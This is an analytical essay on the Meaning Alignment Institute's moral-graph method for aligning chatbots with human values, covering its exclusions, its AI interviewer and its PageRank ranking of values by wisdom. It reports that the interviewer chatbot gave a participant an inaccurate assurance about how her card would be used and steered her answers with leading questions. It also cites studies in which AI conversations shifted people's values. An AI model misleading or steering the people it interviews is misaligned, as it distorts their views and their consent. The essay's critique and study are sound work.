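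Values-Based Data Science & Design, a superseded draft by Edelman, describes the same change within one person. Andrew believes that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so on Monday he denounces lies and tries to set an example. By Tuesday he has found that being honest improves his relationships and his mood, and the threat to civil society is no longer a strong reason for him. His honesty on Monday belongs to what Edelman calls a social vision, and it becomes the kind of policy that the draft treats as a value only on Tuesday. Edelman regards this as progress from theory to experience, but Andrew has also moved from a reason that concerned everybody to one that concerns his own life.

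The designers could answer that they asked people what a chatbot should consider when it replies to one person, not what the law should be, and a personal criterion may be right for that purpose. A card could even include "people this decision will affect who have no say in it". That would preserve much of the abolitionist's concern but leave open what those people are owed, which is what he and the planter disagreed about.

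### "Bad values"

The most ambitious exclusion is in the Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post, which gives "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as examples of "bad values" but says that by its definition they are not values. When a participant offers one, the interviewer is supposed to find a relatable motive behind it, such as protecting his community or taking agency over his situation. The participant has to agree that this motive captures what he meant.

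The exclusion is appealing because few people want a model trained on white supremacy. Many people who join hateful movements are probably looking for safety or a sense of control, and an interviewer who finds that out has learned something a poll would miss.

The 2024 paper's formal definition of a value does not exclude objectionable values. A swindler may watch for gullible people and for the moment when their caution slips, long after he has stopped needing the money, because he thinks the purpose of a clever man's life is to outwit fools. He uses these criteria when he makes choices, and he considers attending to them part of living well. His view isn't an ideological statement either, since he has no social order to justify. He therefore has a value under the definition. So does a white supremacist who thinks that a good life includes attending to the race of his neighbors, once an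 interviewer has set aside his views about how to run the country.

The institute could defend its claim by assuming that everyone who holds a "bad value" holds it for the sake of something better. In that case the swindler doesn't exist, and patient questioning will always reach a decent motive. That may be true of most people, but it is a hopeful theory about human nature and doesn't follow from a definition. The other defence is that the designers won't accept cruel values, which is reasonable but is a moral judgment of their own.

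The relatable version also leaves out information that a model would need. "Protecting my community" doesn't specify who belongs to the community or whom it needs protection from, so the white supremacist and the black family next door could both approve the card. If he later asked the model how to keep that family off his street, the card's wording would give it no reason to refuse. The reason would have to come from another source, perhaps another card or the model's earlier training.

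### Winners and losers

The process also excludes collective goals, meaning what a group wants for itself. The launch post describes three points where this happens. The interview is designed to draw out the values a group shares and leave out its goals. On the next screen, the word "wise" is meant to discourage people from picking what serves their own side. The final comparison of values is based on the assumption that people can find a balance that suits everyone.

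The institute acknowledges that this is acceptable only if most problems have such win-win solutions. In its post, it explains that democracy can mean searching for a wise outcome that no individual could reach alone, or making sure that one group, perhaps the rulers, loses because its victory would be bad for everyone else. The process suits the first purpose and "should not be used" for the second. It should also resist misuse by the powerful against the powerless and by majorities against minorities.

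The designers hoped to detect win-lose conflicts as cycles in the graph. If two groups are really fighting for their interests, each will claim that its own value is the more comprehensive, and the arrows between the values will form a circle. In the launch post, the designers proposed removing those arrows, erasing the related votes and leaving the dispute to some other mechanism. The 2024 trial paper reports one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows.

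This alarm works best when the two sides are about equally strong. Imagine that a developer asks the people of a region how a chatbot should advise a farmer who wants to fence off land that a few herding families cross with their animals. The herders, who are 3% of the participants, want to keep their route. Because that is a collective goal, the interviewer asks about the value behind it and produces a card about honoring the ways of one's grandparents. The farmers get a card about caring for the land. Most voters are farmers, and when they read a story about someone who moves from the herders' value to theirs, they judge that he has become wiser. The herders disagree, but they are too few to keep that judgment out of the graph. No cycle appears, so the graph records the dispute over the route as a gain in wisdom.

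The early filters make this worse by removing the evidence that the later check depends on. If the herders had been able to say "we need to cross here" in the interview, anyone reading the cards could have seen that the answer would benefit some people at others' expense.

In a footnote to the launch post, the institute hopes for the opposite outcome. It expects minorities to do well often, because others will recognize the wisdom of their insights into their own situation after reading them. This may well happen when the majority has nothing to lose by agreeing. But the farmers in the example could be moved by the herders' card and still want the fence.

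When a cycle does appear, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest giving different people separate personalized models, or using another method such as voting. A vote would let the majority decide the herders' case. Separate models would each favor the values of their own users, which is close to the proliferation of rival models that the process was meant to prevent, according to the launch post. The farmer and the herders would also still have to share the land.

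## Does the interview find a participant's values or reshape them?

A participant in moral-graph elicitation arrives with an opinion, talks to a chatbot for a few minutes and leaves with a card. The interview may have uncovered a value she already held, or helped her produce one she would not otherwise have had. The trial's results fit both accounts, but the one conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full suggests that the chatbot supplied much of the card's content.

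### Four ways of asking

The interviewer usually starts by asking about similar choices and can then ask about the underlying good behind a rule, the participant's own history or a role model. If a man says that ChatGPT should tell the parent in the homework scenario to take the computer away, the chatbot could ask what he notices when he decides whether to be firm with his own children, what firmness makes possible, when it has worked for him, or which of his teachers was firm in a good way. These are sensible questions and much easier to answer than "What are your values?", but they all assume that a value of the right kind lies behind his answer. The question about the underlying good comes closest to asking for a justification, but only in terms of what he notices or what the rule brings about, and none of the four calls for an argument that the rule is correct.

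### One interview from start to finish

The printed conversation is an unusually hard case, because the designers' scoring prompt rated its first message the most ideological of all the first messages on abortion. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in acting on religious teachings. It then asked for a story about a decision she had based on these values, without first asking what good her rule serves, which was the designers' strategy for responding to rules.

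She answered instead by arguing that God said "Thou shalt not kill", that people in ancient times knew how to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the commandment. The chatbot didn't respond to this argument. It remarked that her faith strongly influenced her decisions and asked about a difficult one in which faith had guided her. Its first summary had included the sacredness of life, but the chatbot never mentioned that again.

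This time she told a story, but not the kind the chatbot had asked for. In college, when she was already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot said she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, though she had not said so. When it asked what stood out to her now, she answered that she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot inferred that she valued, in part, maturation, reflection and changes in perspective. But someone can be glad she changed her mind because she was wrong before, without valuing changes of mind in themselves.

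The chatbot next asked which feelings or thoughts were meaningful. She said that she thinks of how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried, and that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. In the chatbot's summary, she pays attention to her own fear and worry when she makes decisions, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcome. It had turned a memory of being frightened into a criterion of choice, and an admission that she hadn't thought something through into a habit of doing so. (She may have meant that she has since learned to. The chatbot didn't ask.)

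The chatbot then asked whether these things opened up new possibilities for her. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. Just before the card, it asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she agreed to both, nearly repeating its wording. The designers had told the chatbot to check that a criterion matters in its own right, but this question doesn't check that. If anything, greater confidence is a reason to think of reading the Bible as a means to an end.

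The interview led to a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she had used neither word. It leaves out how other people would feel, which she had mentioned when the chatbot asked what she attends to. Some of the wording could have come from another person's interview, if the software had matched her card with an older one. That would explain the words she hadn't used, but it would also make the card a less direct record of her conversation.

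### What the chatbot promised her

One participant approved her card on the condition that the user was a Christian. She believed other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of users from other religions, which was what she had objected to. She said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false God. The chatbot then asked her to consider only ChatGPT's interactions with her. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, with the wording of the card unchanged.

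The assurance was wrong, and the participant had understood her card better than the chatbot did. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, the goal was "one fine-tuned model" that would work for Republicans, Democrats and people of different cultures. Developers would apply the highest-ranked cards to whoever was talking to the model. If "Religious Adherence" had ranked highest, the model could have helped a Muslim who asked about fasting adhere to Islam, because the card refers to whatever the user believes.

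A better interviewer could have avoided this mistake by adding "when the user is a Christian" to the card, or by telling her that the card might guide conversations with people of other faiths and letting her withdraw it. (Whether the process can be fair to people who think only one religion is true is a larger question about its neutrality.) But the error also affects the evidence, because the designers rely on participants' approval to show that the cards are accurate, and this participant approved a use of her card that nobody was planning.

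Her card then joined a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues describe her card as substantially less ideological than her first message, and the winning card as less ideological still.

Suppose her younger self, a frightened Christian inclined to have an abortion, had asked ChatGPT for advice. The participant's advice in her first message was "Don't do it." A model that followed the winning card would ask her about her faith and her conscience, and might well end up supporting the abortion. Many people would think this the better response, but it is hard to see it as a deeper statement of the view the participant brought to the interview. Other participants' votes account for the last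 step, but the interview had already replaced a claim about killing with one about religious adherence.

### Did participants recognize themselves?

The woman in the transcript was presumably among the 97% of participants who reached a values card. That figure doesn't show how a participant's card relates to what they thought before the interview.

The comparison between how ideological people were and how well represented they felt is more informative. The ideology scores came from a prompt used to rate people's first messages for slogans that ignored the specifics of the question, moral judgments of others, and attempts to persuade. The designers thought strongly ideological people might see the process as a dishonest attempt to convert them, but the scores did not correlate with people's survey answers about whether their values expressed what they cared about.

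This counts in the process's favor, because a chatbot that overrode people's convictions would probably have annoyed the people who held them most strongly. It is weaker evidence that the cards captured those convictions, because the prompt mostly measures how somebody writes. A participant who calmly explained why a fetus has a right to life might score lower than one who asserted it forcefully, though they hold the same view. The survey question also combined a participant's own card with other people's cards that she had voted for.

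The ratings also left little variation for ideology to explain, because nearly nine in ten participants felt well represented. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with its ratings of how relevant people's answers to an interviewer were. Almost every answer got the top score, so the paper concludes that its measure could only distinguish on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

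Even a perfect rating would not show whether a participant held the value before the interview, because people may recognize themselves just as readily in a value they formed while helping to make the card. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people fill in a questionnaire about moral questions, then secretly reversed some of the statements they had rated. Many people did not notice and went on to defend the opposite of what they had first said. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed people whom an AI had interviewed, and appropriately uses their ratings to support claims about comfort and clarity, but not about the accuracy or depth of the material.

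The institute's October 2023 report goes further and claims that the cards represent what people care about "even more than their prior responses". To show this, the institute would have had to ask participants to rate their first answers too, but the survey questions it describes are only about the cards and the process.

### Discovery and construction

On the discovery reading, the participant already had the value, but the slogan obscured it. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes the process this way, as filtering out ideological slogans "to reveal underlying criteria". The woman in the transcript fits this reading, since she cared about living by her faith before she used the chatbot.

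The construction reading draws on decades of research in psychology. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of winning a little and the other with a small chance of winning a lot. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting an existing preference, both questions should have given the same ranking. People seem to work out many preferences when asked for them, and the way they are asked seems to affect the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic collected much of the later work in *The Construction of Preference* (2006).

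An interview can work similarly. The woman talked about killing when she discussed the commandment, and about fear, other people's feelings and the Bible when the chatbot asked about her time in college. She was sincere throughout, and the card drew on what she said in the second half of the conversation.

The construction reading is more plausible for her card than for her belief that abortion is wrong. She did not make up that belief on the spot, as a person might make up a price for a bet. But the card records what a chatbot should attend to when it advises a stranger, and she had probably never thought about that.

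Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, take a position between finding values and reshaping them. They think people have latent values but have to construct concrete preferences from them in unfamiliar situations, and that reflection helps. In one study, 21 students watched a simulated farm worker picking apples and said when it was behaving respectfully. A language model then guessed what each student was looking for and suggested other things to consider, and afterwards the students judged 50 more scenes. In a second study, nine other people went through a similar process with dilemmas for self-driving cars. Across the two studies, the system predicted people's judgments 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue.

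That is a better test than a satisfaction survey because it compares what the system learned with choices people made later. But everyone made those choices after the dialogue, so the test can't show whether the dialogue found their values or reshaped them. If the language model had talked a student into caring about who owned the orchard, its predictions would have improved too.

Taylor wouldn't have accepted that the interview simply discovers a participant's values either. In "What Is Human Agency?" he argues that putting what matters to us into words changes it, though our words can still be more or less faithful to it. On this view, the interview can clarify a participant's values or shift them a little without being at fault, as long as the new words are faithful to her. But Taylor describes a person struggling to find the words herself, whereas in the abortion interview the chatbot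 proposed most of them and the participant agreed or disagreed.

### Studies of AI interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model. The model asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected about 65% more text. Raters found the answers equally relevant and detected no difference in how specific they were, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. So a chatbot can collect usable material, but the researchers didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion.

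They had also told both kinds of interviewer to ask one question at a time and to avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answer. The abortion interviewer often broke both rules. It asked two questions in most of its turns, and "does it help you feel more confident in your decisions?" is clearly a leading question. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) describes an interviewer designed to pursue relevant subjects that the participant raises and the researchers hadn't planned for. Such an interviewer might have asked the woman why she thinks the baby has a soul, or what follows for the girl if it does.

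An interview can be distorted when the interviewer agrees too readily with the participant, or the participant with the interviewer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy in a chatbot as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. The values interviewer warmly told the woman that her faith journey had been significant, and such warmth may make it awkward to turn down a card. But people may also find it easier to refuse a machine than a person. In Guven and colleagues' experiment, five of the 20 students interviewed by the model used a button to skip questions, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. The woman in the transcript was also willing to say no.

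Another concern is that the result may depend on which model asks the questions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot told to stay neutral to study the views of 571 people in Germany on migration. Shortly before they began, they tried their instructions on the newer GPT-5, but it lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they stayed with GPT-4o. *AInterviewer* (2026) warns that limited control over how a model words its questions can make interviews hard to compare. Two participants in the values trial could have received different cards partly because the chatbot asked them different questions.

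Wuttke and colleagues asked about attitudes only after the interview, so their study can't show whether the interview changed them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values before and after in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, which is the most relevant evidence on the question. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the models to support participants' reasoning without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

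The conversations still changed what people said was important. People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests and less to relations with others than the readers did, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinion of the model did not predict how much they shifted, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings.

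The study used a different idea of values and a different kind of conversation, so we can't infer from it which way the institute's chatbot would push people, if it does. But the chatbot steers more openly than the models in the study did, since its task is to lead people from slogans and rules to something else. It also produces the card right after the conversation, when a temporary shift would be largest. The effects can be much bigger when persuasion is the aim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed political attitudes more than elite debaters did, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

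### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

Researchers could randomly assign people to interviewers with different theories of value, or to no interviewer. One group would talk to the institute's chatbot. Another would talk to a chatbot that asks what people owe one another and records principles along with the reasons for them. A third would spend the same time writing on their own. Participants would rate the same criteria and principles, such as "whether the girl has someone wise to talk to" and "abortion kills a person", before the session, after it, and again a month later. Some should skip the first rating, because asking people about their values can change what they report.

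If the institute's interview finds existing values, its participants should rate the criteria on their cards about as highly before the interview as after it. A month later, they should still be able to pick out their own card from several plausible ones. People in the other two groups should care about much the same criteria, even though no one steered them toward those criteria. If the interview constructs values, each group should move toward the kind of answer its interviewer was looking for, and people in all the groups should still feel well represented.

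The delayed retest would detect short-lived effects like the one Rahman and colleagues found, but a lasting change wouldn't prove that the interview had found values the participant already held. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot built to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later. Because persuasion can last too, the ratings from before the interview matter a great deal.

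The groups might also rate both the criteria and the principles highly from the start, and then give each interviewer whichever it asked for. Neither chatbot would then have invented anything, but the institute would have recorded one real value and left out another. It would need a reason for building the graph from the one it recorded.

The researchers could test which of the two matters more to people by asking participants, at the end of the month, to choose between two unlabeled replies to the Christian girl. The woman in the transcript would choose between a reply that helps the girl follow her own religious beliefs, as "Religious Adherence" recommends, and one that tells the girl that abortion is wrong and why.

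## What makes one value wiser than another?

A model with an accurate set of values cards still needs a way to choose when two cards apply to the same conversation and support different replies. Klingefjord and colleagues considered averaging the cards, choosing the most popular ones, or picking those that appeal to the widest range of people. They rejected all three options, partly because people's values "change productively over time". An average would stay close to what most people already think and lose what a few have since learned. They rank the cards by wisdom instead, so they have to define wisdom.

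### The definition

Under definition 2.3 of the paper, a person considers one value wiser than another if, once they learn to choose by it, they no longer need the other in that context. They must also no longer need it for the right kind of reason. For example, the wiser value may have clarified what was really important about the other, or balanced it adequately with other important values.

Without the requirement that a wiser value clarify what was really important in the old one, the definition would count some sad changes as wisdom. Suppose a nurse used to sit with frightened patients but stopped because years of night shifts wore her down. She now chooses by efficiency instead of compassion, and may not miss the old value. To decide whether she became wiser, somebody has to judge whether efficiency clarified what mattered in compassion. "Clarified", "really important" and "adequately"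 are all evaluative words, so the people applying the definition, who in the trial were the participants, have to make the moral judgment themselves.

The designers intended this because they wanted to approach morality without a final justification, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule that everyone should maximize pleasure. An editor can tell that a second draft is clearer than the first without a theory of perfect prose. A participant can likewise recognize that one value improves on another without knowing which value is best. The graph collects many of these small improvements.

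### Taylor on moral progress

The clarification route comes from Charles Taylor, who calls such an improvement an "epistemic gain". In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), he argues that people despair of moral argument because they expect it to work like a proof, from premises everyone must accept. He recommends arguing about transitions. If you hold view X, I don't have to prove that view Y is correct, only show you that moving from X to Y would correct a mistake, for instance by removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or bringing in something you had neglected.

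One of his examples is Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete realizes that he has been assuming, without quite thinking it, that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. He would never have defended that principle, and once he sees it clearly he gives it up. He can be confident that he has grown because he knows how the change came about.

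Taylor thinks whole societies can change in a similar way. Crowds in the eighteenth century cared about suffering but still watched gruesome executions, because they believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the cosmos and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, their concern about suffering could carry more weight.

The designers' commitment to moral progress is therefore reasonable, at least for some changes. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the rejection of slavery as an example of a change that would look arbitrary in a mere record of preferences. The example is awkward for moral-graph elicitation, however, because the process treats a call to abolish slavery as ideological and keeps it out of the graph.

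Taylor is also more cautious than definition 2.3, under which a person who adopts the wiser value no longer needs the old one. He thinks we almost certainly lost some goods that belonged to older ways of life in coming to accept universal respect. He also limits what an argument about a transition can establish. Showing that Y improves on X need not imply anything for people who hold a third view.

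*Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability* (2000) argues that Taylor's method ends in relativism, and that even a successful argument of this kind wouldn't show that someone who still rejected its conclusion was irrational. The criticism concerns Taylor and not the moral graph, but it is relevant to participants who vote against an arrow, because they may have understood the story perfectly well.

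### Chang on balancing

The balancing route comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a department has to choose between two philosophers, one more original and the other clearer. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) argues that a "more comprehensive value" determines how much originality should count against clarity. Here that value is philosophical talent, which includes both qualities. It also explains why the candidates' looks are irrelevant.

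Chang believes this holds even when the values seem to have little in common. Saving a drowning baby is better than keeping your expensive Italian shoes dry, so there must be something by which to compare the two. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang applies the idea to conflicts between morality and self-interest in general. The comprehensive value often has no name. She points out that two secretaries in 1950 could agree that one boss behaved worse than another before anyone had the term "sexual harassment".

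*Full-Stack Alignment* gives an example closer to a chatbot's work. Honesty and tact can conflict, but someone who cares about respecting the person she is talking to may be able to tell when each should come first.

Chang's account doesn't quite support the claim that the wiser value makes the other unnecessary. You can't respect a friend in conversation without noticing whether you are telling him the truth, just as you can't judge philosophical talent without considering originality. The designers could reply that honesty survives inside the wider value, since their 2023 launch post allowed for one value to contain another. But the card for respect would then have to describe how honesty and tact trade off, and a card lists considerations without weighting them. Even fixed weights wouldn't be enough for Chang, because a consideration's importance varies with circumstances. How much a sandwich's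 low price matters, for example, depends on how much money you have.

She also denies that every set of considerations can be combined into a single value. If you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, you wouldn't know where to begin. You could declare that mathematical beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but you would have made up what she calls a "Frankenstein" value. She admits that it is a deep mystery why some values form a real unity and others don't. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticizes her reasons for thinking that rational choice needs unified values.

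So her theory gives the designers a reason to look for balancing values, but no way to recognize one. A language model that has to connect two cards can easily produce a Frankenstein value, and a participant who reads a fluent story about it may not notice.

### From two cards to an arrow

Before anyone votes, GPT-4 proposes both the pair of cards and the direction of the move between them. Participants can only answer yes, no or not sure.

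The move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" applies to the context "When motivation is an issue". The model classed both cards as fundamentally about achievement and personal growth, then revised the old card's items. For example, strategies for instilling discipline became ways of guiding someone towards their passions.

In the story participants read, the narrator used to push himself through routines and often felt exhausted. Then he talked to a friend about astronomy and read about it for hours without having to force himself. He concluded that curiosity was a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Most voters agreed that he had become wiser, and the arrow went into the graph.

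The voters may well have been right about the astronomer. But the model's preparatory notes are about instilling discipline in another person, and the finished story has no child in it. The ten-year-old at his computer may already have plenty of curiosity, so a voter could be glad for the astronomer and still think the boy needs a timetable.

The reason given for the arrow is also a problem. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that curiosity gets at the shared good more effectively than discipline does. This compares the two as means to achievement, but the process counts a criterion as a value only if it is not merely a means. A woman might think that sticking with a dull task is part of living well, whatever comes of it. This explanation doesn't clarify what she saw in discipline, but assumes that she wanted something else all along. The designers could reply that a person can value discipline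 both as a means and for its own sake. That is true, but a comparison of results leaves out the part that makes it a value.

Taylor's account suggests a test for such arrows. He holds that a transition counts as a gain only if nobody could tell an equally plausible story in the other direction. For discipline and curiosity, the reverse story is easy to write:

> I used to follow whatever interested me. I took up astronomy, then the guitar, then Italian, and dropped each one when it got difficult. A friend persuaded me to practise the guitar for twenty minutes every morning, whether I felt like it or not. A year later I could play. I realized that I had loved every new interest for the feeling of making progress, and that I had only ever made real progress through discipline.

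The shared good is the same as before, and many readers would probably say this narrator became wiser too. If both stories persuade people, neither shows that one value is wiser than the other. The designers could easily check this by giving the reverse stories to a separate group and keeping an arrow only when people find the story in one direction much more persuasive than its reverse. Participants in the trial could reject a story, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't describe a test with reversed stories.

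"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" acknowledges the general danger. It calls for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants, and suggests replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. This would help because a real change leaves evidence. Pete's family can see whether he has become easier to live with, but no one can check on the astronomer, because he is invented.

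Still, a story gives a voter more to go on than two lists would, and people often judge a friend's change of heart by hearing how it came about. Taylor himself thinks that moral arguments often take the form of a narrative. The weakness is that the story's writer is asked to make the change look like a gain.

### Gains in wisdom and shifts in focus

A third parenting card was about fostering a healthy family environment. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants agreed that neither this card nor "Igniting Curiosity" was better. A parent who moved from curiosity to the family environment would have decided that some other good mattered. The designers call this a "shift in focus", and it does not add an arrow to the moral graph.

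The distinction makes sense, since a man who gives up chess for gardening hasn't necessarily learned anything about chess. But where the line falls depends on how broadly someone describes the shared good. If both cards are about helping the boy to flourish, a parent might say she used to think he needed interests and now sees that he needed a home where people took an interest in him. That sounds like a clarification. Under a narrower description, even discipline and curiosity don't share a good, since discipline is about carrying on without wanting to and curiosity is about wanting to. The model sets the level of description when it determines what two values are "really about".

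The model also writes the contexts within which participants vote. Chang separates the question of how considerations compare from the question of which considerations ought to count, which comes first. A teacher who talks only about what interests him may have failed to see that his student's needs matter at all, which is a different mistake from giving them too little weight. The context "When motivation is an issue" treats the boy's trouble as a lack of motivation, for which curiosity is a natural remedy. "When a child neglects his duties" would describe the same situation but make discipline look much better.

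### Following the arrows

Moral-graph elicitation uses PageRank to find the winning card for a context, rather than simply counting the arrows that point to each card. In PageRank, an arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that itself ranks highly.

Imagine a reader wandering around the graph. At each card she usually follows an arrow to a wiser card, but sometimes she jumps to a card at random. A card's score is the share of her time that she spends there. The probability that she follows an arrow is called the damping factor, and people often set it to 0.85. (Klingefjord and colleagues don't give their setting.)

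Take a graph of five cards. Three of them each have an arrow to card A, and A has an arrow to card D. No arrow leads out of D, so from there she jumps to any of the five with equal probability. Write *x* for the score of each of the three lowest cards, which she reaches only by random jumps. Every card gets that much, and A and D get more from their arrows:

- x = 0.15/5 + 0.85 × D/5
- A = x + 0.85 × 3x = 3.55x
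- D = x + 0.85 × A ≈ 4.02x

The five scores add up to 1, so the three lowest cards get about 0.095 each, A gets about 0.336 and D gets about 0.380. D scores highest with only one incoming arrow, although A has three.

The result depends on the damping factor, an apparently technical setting that determines how far one judgment at the top of a chain can outweigh several lower down. In a graph of this shape, D beats A only if the number of cards pointing to A is less than 1/(1 − damping factor). At 0.85 the limit is about 6.7, so A would win with seven cards pointing to it. With three, A would win if the damping factor were below two-thirds.

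The Meaning Alignment Institute had anticipated this kind of choice in its launch post. It proposed a setting for how far to climb the "wisdom gradient", and hoped for a model that was wiser than most users would expect but still based on what those users had contributed.

### Trusting other people's judgment

The launch post defends such chains with an example. If Alice considers Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty considers Carla's wiser still, we might count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, because she has already accepted that Betty is wise about this sort of thing. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world for the best person they know and then following the referrals, rather than having everyone vote for a candidate.

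Referrals work well when people who are skilled at something can also judge that skill in others. A good carpenter can usually recognize a better one, while most customers can't. The designers think something similar happened with "Informed Autonomy", a card from the abortion scenario that rose in the PageRank order as more people took part.

The example of Alice and Betty fits the 2023 plan better than the trial, though. Under that plan, participants would compare other people's values with their own. In the trial, the software picked stories close to a participant's concerns, but the stories didn't have to include her own card. The people who voted for the arrow from A to D may therefore never have lived by A. Alice would then be relying on strangers who found a story convincing but have no special claim to know whether D is wiser than A.

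A chain can also go wrong when every vote is sensible, because the good that two values share can change from one story to the next. Discipline gives way to curiosity because both are about achievement. Suppose that curiosity then gives way to a card about delight, because both are about enjoying the world. A parent who cared about discipline for the sake of achievement has lost what she cared about by the second step. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity, meaning that if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. They believe the trial supports this for one step and ask for more research.

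Taylor's warning about third views applies here too. If we added a sixth card with no arrows to the example, it would get the same score as the three at the bottom, even though nobody had judged it less wise than another card. The model might never have paired it with one.

### When neither value is wiser

PageRank gives each card a numerical score, so one of any two cards must rank higher unless they tie. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) denied that anything of value is ever incomparable, but argued that things compare in more ways than people suppose. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she rejects the view that one item must always be better than, worse than or equal to another, because two items can also be "on a par".

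Suppose a young woman could become a vet or a violinist and, after much thought, considers neither life better. An extra hundred dollars a year for the vet probably wouldn't settle the matter, though it should if the two lives were exactly equal. In other work, Chang uses cases like this to argue that parity differs from equality.

Igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment may be on a par in this way, but the graph cannot record that. A missing arrow could also mean that voters were divided or that the model never presented the comparison to them. If both cards competed in the same context, PageRank could rank one higher because of an arrow from a third card, even though that arrow does not compare the two. A more comprehensive value, such as being a good parent, would not necessarily help, because the two cards might be comparable in those terms and still be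 on a par.

Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams raise a deeper difficulty. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Berlin argued that some of the things people rightly value most conflict, so we can't have all of them in full and have to accept a loss. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams argued that when somebody faces two conflicting obligations and rightly acts on one, the other doesn't disappear. She may reasonably regret what she did, even though she would do it again. No published critic appears to have used these arguments against the moral graph.

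A woman promises her dying father that she will never sell the family farm. Years later her son falls ill, and she sells it because she has no other way to pay for his treatment. Hardly anyone would say she was wrong. If GPT-4 had to describe this as a gain in wisdom, it would look for what the two values were really about and would presumably settle on the family. The woman in its story would realize that being loyal to her father had always meant looking after the people he loved, so she no longer needs to think about the promise. That story is consoling, but it treats a real loss as if she had only misunderstood her promise. She broke her word to her father, and she may think she owes it to him to feel bad about it.

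Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts between values are illusory, either because one side has offered a slogan or because the two values belong in different contexts. For the rest, they look for a balancing value, which might be a way to do both things at once or a third thing that goes deeper than either. They don't claim that every conflict has a solution. If they can't find a balancing value, they leave the pair without a recommendation, as they did for a few pairs in the trial. They also have no answer for values whose arrows form a circle. They describe a graph with such gaps as pluralistic.

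This is a good reply to the charge that the designers believe all values fit together, but a weaker one to Williams. The designers find unresolved conflicts by looking for disagreement among voters, whereas the woman's conflict is within herself. Nearly everyone would approve of the sale, so the vote would not reveal her conflict, and the promise would lose to a wiser card. A model that followed that card might tell her that she has nothing to regret.

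The model still has to answer the parent when there is a gap. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a gap allows for "model discretion", which in practice means that the model's earlier training determines the answer, with no input from the participants. The answer might still be good, perhaps telling the parent that the boy's interests and the mood at home both matter and asking which has been going badly.

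## Does the agreement found in the trial support the theory?

In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues left a pair of values without a recommendation only about 4% of the time, even though they had chosen their three questions to divide people. We would expect roughly this result if people's values are compatible once an interviewer has got past the slogans. But we would also expect it if the process had removed most of what people disagree about before anybody voted.

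### The trial and the survey

The institute recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, though not necessarily in religion or income. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. All the participants together produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows, with one small cycle among the arrows.

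In a follow-up survey, the designers report, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. They counted a four or a five on a five-point scale as agreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report adds that 71% said the process clarified their thinking. Republicans' endorsement of the values they had submitted and voted for was even stronger than Democrats', which is some evidence against the worry that conservatives would feel a chatbot had talked them out of their views.

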